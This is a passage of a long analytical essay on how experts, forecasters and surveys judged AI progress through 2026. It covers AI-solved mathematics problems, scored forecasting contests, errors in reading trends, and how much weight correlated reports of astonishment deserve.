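A month before, Yuen had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem and it had made little progress. Within 24 hours of the announcement, Alpöge had used Fable to solve five of the ten problems, including Yuen's, with a generic prompt and no internet access. Much of the ability Yuen was reacting to had therefore existed before Astra became known, but he had tried the wrong model. His test of GPT-5.5 made Astra look like a bigger leap than it was. Xiaolei Wu's failed attempts with ChatGPT, described at the start, may have misled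 him in the same way.

Marcus mocked OpenAI for announcing the results without a control group. He was right that the announcement couldn't show how much better Astra was than other models. But Alpöge's test made AI in general look more capable, because it showed that at least two companies' models could solve these problems. The test couldn't show how often Fable would succeed on problems not already known to be solvable by AI. OpenAI researcher Noam Brown said Astra had failed to solve other major problems.

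### Moving the goalposts

By September, people had repeatedly changed what AI would have to do to impress them. Aaronson complained about this and proposed holding them to conditions they had stated in advance. He recalled that twenty years earlier, even his most sceptical colleagues would have said the time to panic was when AI agents escaped containment and solved Millennium problems. Both have now happened. He also applied the rule to himself, admitting that he was wrong about how important AI would be and that Yudkowsky was right.

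Aaronson's memory of what people said in 2006 is not a dated record, so hindsight may have sharpened it. A condition can turn out to be badly chosen, as Hofstadter found when a chess program that could do nothing else beat Kasparov. Litt handled this problem better than most. In January, when he still thought he would probably win, he said that an *Annals* paper was a "very poor proxy" for whether AI had overtaken mathematicians. Nobody can dismiss this as an excuse, because he said it before losing, and he conceded anyway.

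Some lowering of a problem's reputation after AI solves it is correct reasoning. On the podcast, Litt said that a solution by AI is partly a sign that the AI is capable and partly a sign that the problem was easy. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, and are 80% sure that a certain problem is hard. A strong model would solve a hard problem 40% of the time and an easy one 90% of the time. A weak one would manage 2% and 50%. If the model solves the problem, the likelihood ratio in favour of "strong" is

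(0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.90) / (0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.50) ≈ 4.3

The probability that the model is strong should now be 81%, and the probability that the problem is hard should be only about 55%. Aaronson describes the mistake of lowering the second probability without raising the first.

Someone who was certain beforehand that the problem was hard would have a likelihood ratio of 0.40/0.02, or 20, and should be 95% sure that the model is strong. This is the main reason an expert's surprise can be better evidence than an outsider's. Experts often know who has tried a problem, for how long and with what methods. Mowshowitz quotes a mathematician, posting as neppy, who thinks mathematics is finished when AI solves a problem in somebody else's field. When the problem is in neppy's own field, neppy thinks AI has beaten Dan, the only person who had seriously tried it in ten years.

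Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes an Epoch benchmark of 68 significant Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose the problems, and models must prove or disprove them in Lean within a fixed budget. Anyone who later calls one of them easy will be contradicting a judgement on record.

### Why experts still lagged

Mathematicians could check each result and usually knew how hard the problem had been, but they couldn't tell from this what the next model would do. Before August, they also lacked access to the strongest models, and those who tried public ones often found them little use.

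Litt's field showed him less of what AI could do than some of his colleagues saw in theirs. He said in the podcast that models were much weaker in algebraic geometry and number theory than in areas such as optimisation, where writing code helps and training data is easier to produce. He recognised that people in those areas might be getting more out of AI, but his impressions came mostly from his own work. In the December market on the bet, traders gave AI a 56% chance, about twice his figure, though many of them knew far less mathematics.

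He had also based his forecast on a theory of what models lacked. He thought the biggest obstacle was that they couldn't do tasks that take a person six months, and he expected them to produce good mathematical research at about the same time as they could complete software projects of that length. The mathematics came first, since METR's and Naam's estimates of software time horizons were still in hours or days when the ten August results appeared. Experts can usually explain why AI cannot yet do something, and they are then tempted to ignore trends that don't depend on that explanation.

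By November, Aaronson had stopped trusting such explanations. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) describes a dinner the night before Alpöge's announcement, where someone asked whether an AI proof of the hypothesis was still several years off. Aaronson answered that nobody should be sure of that any more, because AI had already proved a partial result about where the zeros of the Riemann zeta function can lie. A week earlier, according to Yudkowsky, forecasters still expected a proof in 2035. Aaronson's answer was wiser than theirs, but nobody can score it because he gave no date or probability.

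### Problems and the rest of mathematics

Many mathematicians accept all of these results and still deny that AI can do mathematics in the full sense. Litt sees his job as understanding things, and theorems as a test of whether he has understood. Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, argues that machines now produce "a real but narrow part of mathematics", and that theorems were always a by-product of the work. Bessis, in *The fall of the theorem economy*, describes a theorem he calls his second-best result, although it takes only a few pages to prove once the preliminaries are right. Most of the difficulty was in choosing the right general setting, which a count of solved problems would not measure.

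Some AI proofs also leave people with very little understanding. In August, Alpöge announced that a six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, which settled a long-standing question in geometry. The geometer Mohammed Abouzaid told Quanta Magazine that the accompanying paper, nearly 100 pages produced with Claude, was very badly written. Aaronson doubted that anyone had yet read and understood OpenAI's 166 pages on Navier–Stokes. Yuen thought an afternoon would be enough to check the calculations in the proof about quantum games, but could not see why anyone would have thought of the approach. In June, more than 3,000 mathematicians signed the Leiden Declaration, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) traces partly to worries that AI-generated results were causing confusion about what had been proved.

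Litt raised these objections before AI started solving famous problems, so they don't look like moved goalposts. In January, he listed what he wanted to see from AI, including an interesting new definition, a conjecture about some undiscovered phenomenon, a new technique and the development of a theory. After the August results, Brown agreed that Astra was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

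A forecaster should therefore treat "AI will solve most well-known open problems" and "AI will do what mathematicians do" as separate claims. The events of 2026 are much stronger evidence for the first. The second is also harder to check. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but only mathematicians can decide whether a definition is interesting, and they may need years to find out what it leads to.

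## Expert surveys and forecasting panels, their movements and their scores

Litt's predictions are easy to check because he gave odds and dates, but they come from one person. Organisers of contests, surveys and panels collect dated predictions from hundreds of people before anyone knows the answers. Their records show how far these groups misjudged AI and how they reacted when surprised.

### Early contests, 2021 to 2022

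In August 2021, the Berkeley computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt started a forecasting contest on four AI benchmarks. One was MATH, a set of high school competition problems that his research group had published that year. Forecasters on Hypermind, a platform that pays for accurate predictions, estimated what the best score would be on 30 June of each of the next four years. The best system at the time solved 6.9% of the MATH problems.

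Steinhardt's *AI forecasting one year in* (2022) reports that forecasters predicted a score of 12.7% on the MATH benchmark for June 2022, and the result was 50.3%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of subjects from high school to postgraduate level, they predicted 57.1% and the result was about 68%. Both results were in the far tails of the forecasters' distributions. Progress was somewhat slower than predicted on only one of the four benchmarks, a test that used images altered to fool AI systems.

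The forecasters had some excuses, since the prize money was only $5,000 per benchmark for all four years and Hypermind's software limited how wide a range they could enter. But Steinhardt also paid Samotsvety, a group with a strong forecasting record, about $2,500 for a separate forecast without that limit, and the group gave only about a 25% chance that the best MATH score would be above 50% by 2026.

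Google published the 50.3% result on the day the question closed. Its model, Minerva, raised the record from about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low. A forecaster's score on a single question can depend that much on a release date. The forecasters' prediction for June 2025, just over 50%, would still have been too low after such a delay, because the best score had reached 69.6% by June 2023.

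Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters, and after the surprise he registered his own predictions for the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in* (2023), he reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th, both close to what he expected. The crowd on Metaculus, another forecasting platform, did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU for a second time. Their median was 72.5% when Steinhardt publicly pointed out that combining two existing methods would already give 74.2%, and the actual result was 86.4%.

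The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took place in the same summer and autumn. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics, who answered 172 questions and tried to change each other's minds. The organisers later scored the 38 questions that had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities that each group had given to what actually happened in AI:

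| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score reached | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU score reached | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts gave each outcome two to four times the probability that the superforecasters did. If the outcomes were independent, multiplying the four ratios would give a combined ratio of about 65, which would be very strong evidence that the experts understood AI better. But all four outcomes resulted from the same improvement in language models, so the true figure is much smaller. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

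The participants were too optimistic about climate technology, so they weren't simply cautious about new technology. Experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, but the real figure was 0.01 million. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended the current trend, although many questions were about things that change slowly, which favours such a formula.

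Minerva appeared while the tournament was running, so the organisers recorded forecasts from before and after it. At first, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the best MATH score in 2024 was 55%. They raised their forecasts after Minerva, but apparently not enough. In August 2023, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance that the 2024 result would exceed the superforecasters' new 95th percentile, while the superforecasters' own forecast implied a 5% chance.

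### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters did much better in a survey about AI progress during 2025. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions from 421 people around the end of 2024. Epoch AI reviewed the results with the survey's organisers.

| Question | Value when the survey began | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine learning problems | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
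| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity tasks | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the top national problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The median forecasts were close to the actual results on most benchmarks but poor on AI's effects outside the laboratory. Some forecasters had assumed that companies would avoid publishing high Cybench scores because these would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks. The survey gave an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI calculated that people who expected revenue to triple would still have been far too low had they started from the correct one.

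The nearly perfect FrontierMath median was probably partly luck. In December 2024, while the survey was open, OpenAI announced that its model o3 had scored about 25%, when the previous record was 2%. Forecasts made before the announcement had a median around 30% too low, and those made afterwards had a median around 10% too high. These errors partly cancelled when the organisers combined the two groups.

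This is some of the best evidence that a striking result can improve forecasts. People who had seen o3's score overshot slightly, but their forecasts were still much closer than those of people who hadn't. Part of the overshoot may not have been overreaction, because the 25% score came from OpenAI's own testing, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch's tests, which decided the question.

The participants weren't typical of either experts or the public. The AI Digest recruited most of them through its newsletter and social media. Half of the participants expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. They gave higher benchmark forecasts than the others but scored about as well. Participants' beliefs about when general AI would arrive were therefore little help in predicting how accurate their forecasts for the next year would be.

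### Todd's scoring of 2025 and 2026

The forecasts for 2026 again turned out too low. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most. AI experts had underestimated it less, and only company leaders had been mostly too optimistic. Todd calculates that a reader would have done well by expecting whatever company leaders promised within six months to take six to 18 months.

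Many of the forecasts came from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, a regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Todd joined it in August 2025 and was more bullish than most, but he still predicted a best score of 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. The best score had reached 94% by September, although some of the difference arose because faulty problems were corrected in June. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July.

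On LiveCodeBench Pro, a hard programming benchmark, the median expert predicted scores of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The benchmark's problems change over time, so later scores could fall, but Todd reports the record was already 53% by the end of 2025.

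The largest errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences estimated when AI would solve an open problem like the Millennium problems. Their median answer was about 2054, 28 years too late. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027.

Not every forecast was too low. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on economic growth or employment by now, and there haven't been any. Todd's prediction of $225 billion in revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

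Todd's comparison is less formal than a tournament, because he chose which forecasts to discuss and did not score every group on the same questions. It also covers a period of unusually fast progress, in which anyone who tended to forecast high looks skilled. Company leaders have commercial reasons to forecast high, and they would have looked much worse if progress had slowed. The results for 2025 are another reason not to simply raise every forecast. The AI Digest's respondents overestimated SWE-bench scores, and Cotra, who came third among them, writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts were too high on almost every benchmark.

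### Two ways to misread a trend

Todd blames two mistakes for much of his error. AI had been improving faster since 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether this would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. AI then kept improving at the faster rate.

Rob Wiblin (2026) says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that METR's time horizons doubled every seven months until mid-2024 and every four months after that. Over 28 months, the old trend gives four doublings, or 16-fold growth, and the new one gives seven, or 128-fold. A forecaster who averages the two numbers of doublings expects 5.5, or about 45-fold growth, and will be wrong by a factor of about 2.8 whichever trend continues.

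Splitting the difference between two trends limits the worst possible error. It becomes a mistake when the forecaster treats the halfway point as the most likely result and puts a narrow range around it. If AI will follow one trend or the other, the range has to include both.

Todd's other mistake was to measure progress in percentage points. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in a few months, someone who thinks in points expects it to go from 10% to 12% in a similar period. The first rise was a doubling, though, so the equivalent step on a logarithmic scale is from 10% to 20%.

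Scores can't keep doubling once they pass 50%, so for a whole benchmark it is better to double the odds (the chance of solving a problem divided by the chance of failing). A score that starts at 2% then goes through these values:

2% → 4% → 8% → 14% → 25% → 40% → 57% → 72% → 84% → 91%

Someone who saw the first step and added two points each time would expect 20% at the end instead of 91%. The odds grow by the same factor at each step, but an observer who counts percentage points will see little change for three steps and then a sudden leap. Some reports of an AI breakthrough may describe this steep part of the curve. Scores on real benchmarks don't follow the curve exactly, because the problems aren't evenly spread in difficulty and companies release models at irregular intervals.

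By the end of 2025 Todd had corrected both mistakes, and he says that his forecasts were more accurate afterwards.

### Ranges that are too narrow

A forecaster whose median estimate is wrong can still be well calibrated if the range is wide enough. In late 2024, the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini asked visitors to his website to answer 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030 with 90% confidence intervals instead of single numbers. If people were calibrated, about nine in ten of their intervals would contain the right answer.

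One question in Carlini (2025) asked what share of the contestants in a programming competition the best AI system would beat. Respondents' intervals were so narrow and scattered that no possible result fell inside more than half of them, so Carlini could tell years before the question resolved that at least half of the respondents would be wrong. He found overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AI to take everyone's job and those who thought it was a fad. Some respondents set upper limits below what he believed existing models could already do.

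The AI Digest's respondents, who were volunteers filling in a web form, did much better. They had the option of adding 80% intervals. On the five benchmarks, between 70% and 87% of those intervals contained the result, but for revenue only 58% did. The respondents who gave intervals may also have been more careful forecasters than those who didn't.

### Cotra's revision

Cotra's forecast for 2026, introduced at the start, is a good example of an update that other people can examine. Her January median of 24 hours started from the long-run trend, in which horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year. That trend implied slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026, and she raised the figure in case the faster recent trend continued.

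After METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, Cotra raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence (2026) that she didn't take the 12 hours literally and relied more on the results for individual tasks. Of the 19 tasks that METR thought would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once and four reliably. Agents had also written a web browser and a compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, though these projects had unusually precise specifications.

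Cotra also gave a theoretical reason for expecting faster growth. A one-hour bug fix can't usefully be divided among several people, but a month-long project usually splits into parts, and most year-long projects are collections of shorter ones. If so, agents that can reliably do 80 hours of work might be able to manage much larger projects by dividing them up. She expected this to work only partly, because somebody still has to understand the whole project well enough to divide it.

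Cotra's new figure depends heavily on the starting point. If the horizon doubles every four months from 12 hours in early February, it reaches about 78 hours by the end of December. Starting from 5.3 or 66 hours, the two ends of METR's interval, gives about 34 or 430 hours instead. To reach 100 hours from 12, the horizon would have to double about every three and a half months, so she was assuming slightly faster growth, a higher starting point, or both.

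Later evidence supports the direction of the revision but doesn't settle whether its size was right. Wiblin reports that by July the best models often completed tasks that take people 12 to 24 hours, and METR had no tasks long enough to find their limits. In October, Todd thought models were on track for a horizon of six hours at 80% success by the end of the year, while Naam had estimated 26.7 hours for September. In the spring, METR's figures were about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 at 50% success and 1.5 hours for the best model at 80%. If that ratio of eight still holds, Todd's figure implies a 50% horizon of about 48 hours, and Naam's implies over 200. Both are above Cotra's original median, but only Naam's is above 100 hours.

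The revised forecast also has weaknesses that the January one didn't. Cotra gave no percentiles with it. It may also never resolve, because she described it as what METR would find if it could measure such long tasks. But she recorded what she had believed, what changed her mind and why, which readers of a turning-point report usually have to guess.

She also judged each claim separately. In January she had given a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and other forecasters had told her this was a bit high. After the new evidence she left it at about 10%, because AI research also takes judgment and creativity that software tasks don't test.

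### When researchers expect general AI

Nobody can yet score forecasts of general AI, but people can compare answers to the same question from different years. Researchers' dates were already moving earlier before ChatGPT. In 2016, they gave AI a 50% chance of writing a New York Times bestseller by 2059. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that when another team contacted them again in 2019, their answer was 2034.

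Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers in mid-2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and again in 2023. Some of the 2022 predictions soon failed. For example, respondents expected AI to need years before it could write a high school history essay, but Cotra and Kelsey Piper pointed out on Planned Obsolescence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 did it within months.

Grace's team also asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast's date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2060 to 2047 in one year, while the date for a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. Individual researchers still disagreed widely.

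The dates themselves are not very reliable. Sarma and colleagues note that when the 2023 survey asked about the full automation of labour instead, the answer was 2116, 69 years later than 2047. Lower costs and better performance would surely lead employers to adopt machines sooner than that. But the wording of each question stayed the same from 2022 to 2023, and the date for full automation also moved earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The direction of the change is therefore more informative than any of the dates.

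LEAP's more recent forecasts are surprisingly late. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked when most of its panellists would agree that AI could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median answers of 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, assuming that this happens before 2100. The same experts expected the best 80% time horizon to be 3.4 hours at the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos before the survey closed.

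That error shows that this panel had not caught up with the trend it was asked about. The 2050 estimate could still be right, since someone can underestimate progress on software tasks and be right that other work is much harder.

LEAP also followed the same people over time, which most surveys don't. In 2025 and again nine months later, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. Three-quarters of the participants changed their rating by one point or less, while 15% raised it by more than that and 11% lowered it by more than that. These changes were smaller and less consistently upward than a reader of the programmers' accounts from that winter might have expected.

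### The swings of 2025 and 2026

People who follow AI closely changed their forecasts more often. OpenAI's first reasoning models, o1 and o3, which work through a problem at length before answering, led many of them to expect general AI within a few years. By the second half of 2025, they expected it later again. Metaculus forecasters predicted general AI for July 2031 at the start of that year and for November 2033 by the end, according to Wiblin's essay for 80,000 Hours (2026).

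Wiblin gives several reasons for the longer dates. Companies had trained reasoning models on mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers. People had hoped the skill would carry over to tasks like booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Much of the models' improvement also seemed to come from giving them more time to think. That costs money for every question, and thinking time can't increase a hundredfold again without far more computer chips.

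By the time he published the essay, new coding agents had reversed the mood again. In February he added an update saying that both the earlier swing and the new one had probably gone too far.

The argument about cost has since become weaker. In July, Wiblin reported that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had found that AI's cost on METR's tasks stayed at around 3% of what a person would charge, even as the tasks grew longer. The argument about untidy work has held up better. An AI system running a café in Stockholm hired two baristas and arranged the electricity, but it also ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen that couldn't cook them and used up most of the café's $18,000 in two months. Forecasters who moved their dates later in 2025 were therefore responding to real evidence, some of which later proved wrong.

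Opinions about AI progress changed more than the measured trend did. Epoch's capabilities index, which combines about 40 benchmarks, has risen two to three times as fast since September 2024 as it did before. GPT-5 was on that trend in August 2025, when many people called it a failure.

Wiblin's July review also shows how he reached his own estimate. He sorted the year's evidence by whether it had surprised him rather than by how impressive it was. He was impressed that METR's time horizons had kept doubling every four months, but he had expected it, so he didn't count it. Five developments made him expect general AI sooner, and the poor results on untidy work made him expect it later. Overall, his date moved about a year earlier. He also said that the renaissance in AI mathematics he had once expected hadn't arrived, but four weeks later OpenAI announced Astra's ten results.

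### Impressions inside formal models

Some forecasters use a mathematical model to make their reasons explicit. The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, predicts when a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030.

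Most of their reasons were measurements, such as METR's results for new models and a shorter doubling time. But Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated programmer would need, from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. That saves about 1.6 doublings, which at four months each is just over six months, or about a third of his total change. This calculation assumes steady growth, and the effect would be smaller if growth accelerates, as their model allows.

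In its next update, the AI Futures Project predicted the same event in two other ways, from AI companies' revenue and from how much AI speeds up their programmers. The results were similar to those from time horizons, and Kokotajlo became slightly more confident. But the same people chose the inputs for all three methods, and they acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

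Their estimate of the speedup also draws on surveys of Anthropic's employees, who reported working 1.25 times as fast with AI in autumn 2025 and four times as fast the following spring. The project argues that even if employees exaggerate, the growth is real unless they have started to exaggerate more. This isn't quite right, because the model tracks the speedup minus one. If employees were overestimating their speed by a factor of 1.5, as METR's developers did in early 2025, the true figures would be 0.83 and 2.7. AI would have slowed them down at first, so the surveys would not give a doubling time. The forecast would still move in the same direction, but we could not use the surveys to calculate how fast. The project used a longer doubling time than the surveys implied, which allows for some of this problem.

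### Testing whether beliefs move too much

Ned Augenblick and the economist Matthew Rabin developed a test that can be used to check whether forecasters are irrational when their dates move from 2031 to 2033 and back. Augenblick and colleagues applied it to option prices. The test compares a probability's movement, defined as the sum of its squared changes, with the fall in its uncertainty. The uncertainty of a probability p is p × (1 − p).

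The squared change in a forecast and the fall in its uncertainty should match on average because of conservation of expected evidence. If p is today's probability and q is tomorrow's, q must equal p on average. The average of (q − p)² is then the average of q² − p². The average fall in uncertainty, from p(1 − p) to q(1 − q), is the same amount.

Suppose someone's probability that AI will be able to do a certain job by 2030 goes from 20% to 50%, then 25%, then 55%. The movement is

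0.30² + 0.25² + 0.30² = 0.2425

The initial uncertainty was only 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16, which is how much movement there should be on average by the time the answer is known. This person has already moved more than that, and their uncertainty has risen to 0.55 × 0.45, or 0.2475. Learning the answer will add another 0.20 of movement if the event happens and 0.30 if it doesn't.

Still, this one series can't prove that the person is irrational, because the rule is about averages. Carlsmith's limits on large changes also limit the probability of such a path. A rational forecaster has at most a 2 in 5 chance of rising from 20% to 50%, then at most a 2 in 3 chance of falling to 25%, and then at most a 5 in 11 chance of rising again to 55%. Multiplying these gives about 12%, so up to about one rational forecaster in eight could follow this path, for example if a strong new model appeared, turned out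 not to generalise, and then gave way to a better one. Much the same happened in 2025 and 2026.

Proving that forecasters change their forecasts too much requires many questions with separate causes, so that good and bad luck cancel out. A thousand people answering one question about general AI wouldn't be enough, because they all react to the same news. The test also needs probabilities for a fixed event by a fixed date, so a shift in Metaculus's median year can't be entered directly into the formula.

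A reader asked the AI Futures Project whether another year of data should make its date for automated programming less uncertain. The project said of its uncertainty that "in expectation it should go down or else we're messing something up", but added that it could easily go up. For example, if progress looked slow, the possible dates would spread over more years.

### Whether larger updates led to better forecasts

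If forecasters learn from surprises, those who change their minds more after one should do better on later questions, at least up to a point. Several of the cases fit this. Steinhardt underestimated progress in 2021, changed his approach in 2022 and then forecast two benchmarks well. Todd improved after he stopped averaging the two trends. Hypermind's forecasters had the same surprise as Steinhardt but still set their MMLU forecast too low. The people who had seen o3's result forecast more accurately than those who hadn't.

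None of these comparisons tests the idea properly. Steinhardt and Todd may have improved because they worked harder on their later forecasts, and Steinhardt's success is based on only two questions. The forecasters who saw o3's score had newer information, so their advantage shows that the information was useful, but not that larger reactions to it were better. The same result led Epoch's reviewer to expect, wrongly, that FrontierMath scores would be clearly above 50% by the end of 2025. Atanasov and colleagues found that most forecasters in the Good Judgment Project would have gained slightly from larger revisions, but their questions were about geopolitics.

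A proper test would show many forecasters the same surprising result, record how much each one changed their forecast, and compare their scores on later questions, adjusting for their earlier accuracy. LEAP is well placed to do this because it surveys the same people repeatedly. Some of them answered its question about METR's time horizon before the Mythos result and could have answered it again afterwards. The question resolves at the end of December.

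## How much a reported change of mind should move a forecast

A forecaster who reads an astonished account of a new AI system has to decide how to use it before anyone has properly tested the system. People who have thought about such accounts disagree widely about how much evidence they provide.

### Three positions

Jim VandeHei, chief executive of the news company Axios, has used AI for one to two hours a day for a year, and has given it business data and his medical records. In Axios' *Confessions of an AI lab rat*, he writes that he still finds it "way better than I thought possible". He thinks most people get unimpressive results, assume AI is overhyped and stop too early.

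The best argument for giving weight to a reported change of mind is that experienced users find abilities that tests miss. A benchmark contains only tasks that somebody thought of in advance and could score easily, and the leading benchmarks soon saturate. Usage records may miss some abilities too. In the survey for Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), people said AI could do a larger share of their work than the company's measure of observed use in their occupations suggested. Programmers also noticed in the winter of 2025–26 that coding agents had become worth using, while METR's follow-up trial still couldn't show how much the agents helped.

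But users also find failures that tests miss. METR notes that people usually worry that benchmarks overstate what models can do in practice. In his own article, VandeHei reports that his executives' AI agents keep running into trouble when they have to work with each other, and he calls the gains for business overhyped for now. Anyone who gives weight to his enthusiasm should also give weight to these reservations.

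Altmeyer and colleagues come closest to the view that impressions deserve almost no weight. They write that "it is very tempting to claim surprising human-like achievements of AI", and that people are prone to believe such claims sincerely. They blame the money at stake, the difficulty of understanding the technology, and a research culture that rewards overstatement. They are writing about claims of general intelligence, but their reasoning applies to most turning-point reports. If companies, researchers and users all have reasons to be impressed, many will report astonishment whether or not a system is a real advance, and the likelihood ratio will be close to 1. People also give too much weight to vivid outputs and rarely write about dull ones.

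Altmeyer and colleagues appeal to the sociologist Robert Merton, who argued in 1942 that scientists should suspend judgment on a claim until others have scrutinised it. A journal can do that, but a forecaster can't, because leaving an estimate at 30% after reading a report amounts to judging that the report was equally likely whether or not the forecast event happens. The mathematicians who were astonished in August 2026 were right, and a forecaster who ignored them would have missed some evidence. But most of the evidence was in the proofs, which a forecaster could have used without knowing that anyone was astonished.

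METR's practice illustrates the third position, that an impression should mainly prompt a measurement. METR calls surveys "a flawed but useful complement to other forms of evidence", and when seven people in its survey reported tenfold gains, it looked for the work they had produced. Exaggeration matters less when a person's report is used only to decide where to look.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* applies similar reasoning to AI companies, whose employees see things that outsiders can't. It proposes that companies publish how much of their AI research AI performs, how they divide their computing power, and how well people oversee their AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures, which matters because the company has an interest in how they look. With good data of this kind, forecasters wouldn't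 have to infer the pace of progress from how employees feel.

This third position is the most sensible of the three, but it leaves open what to believe before the measurement is available. Measuring can take months, and METR's trials became harder to run just as developers became more enthusiastic. In the meantime, a forecaster needs a rough calculation.

### Ten reports are rarely ten pieces of evidence

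The lawyer's report described at the start raised a forecast from 30% to 46%, assuming a likelihood ratio of 2. That ratio was a guess. A ratio of 1.5 would have raised the forecast to 39%, and a ratio of 3 would have raised it to 56%.

Now suppose ten lawyers report the same astonishment. If their reports are independent, the ratios multiply:

odds = 30/70 × 2¹⁰ ≈ 439

That is a probability of 99.8%, which is far too high for ten anecdotes, because the calculation treats the reports as independent. The ten lawyers may have used the same model on similar documents, read each other's posts, and expected to be impressed because everyone else was.

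Statisticians have a simple correction for this. Treat each report as a noisy reading of the truth, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors in any two readings. The average of n independent readings has an error variance of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of one reading. If the errors are correlated, the variance of the average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. That is the same variance as this number of independent readings would give:

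n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ten reports and a correlation of 0.8, the effective number of independent reports is 10/8.2, or about 1.2. The combined likelihood ratio is then 2 to the power of 1.2, or about 2.3, which raises the forecast to only 50%, four percentage points higher than one lawyer's report would alone.

| Correlation between errors | Ten reports count as | Forecast after ten reports | Forecast after a hundred |
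|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 0.2 | 3.6 | 84% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 60% | 63% |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 50% | 50% |

If the correlation between reports is ρ, any number of them counts for at most 1/ρ independent reports, which is 1.25 when ρ is 0.8. So finding one person who used a different model on different work should matter much more to a forecaster than finding ninety more people who agree.

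The formula assumes that all reports are equally strong and that every pair of errors is equally correlated. Raising the likelihood ratio to the power of the result also assumes that the errors follow a bell curve with the same spread whether the claim is true or false. Real reports meet none of these conditions exactly. For example, there might be an 80% chance that all ten lawyers are repeating one person's reaction and a 20% chance that they react independently. The correlation between any two reactions would again be 0.8. But if each lawyer would be astonished 60% of the time when the claim is true and 30% when it is false, ten astonished lawyers would have a combined likelihood ratio of just over 2.0, and the forecast would stay at 46%.

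The 0.8 is also an assumption. It refers to shared errors rather than agreement, since people who judge well will agree because they are correct. A forecaster can't estimate it from a social media feed, but can ask whether the writers used the same tools, worked on the same tasks, had the same employer and read the same things. If they had most of these in common, a figure near zero is hard to defend.

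### When only the amazed write

Even independent reports can be worthless if the forecaster sees only those from people who were impressed. Suppose a million people try a new system, and one in 1,000 will be amazed by their experience if some claim about the system is true, but only one in 10,000 if it is false. All the amazed users write about their experience, and nobody else does.

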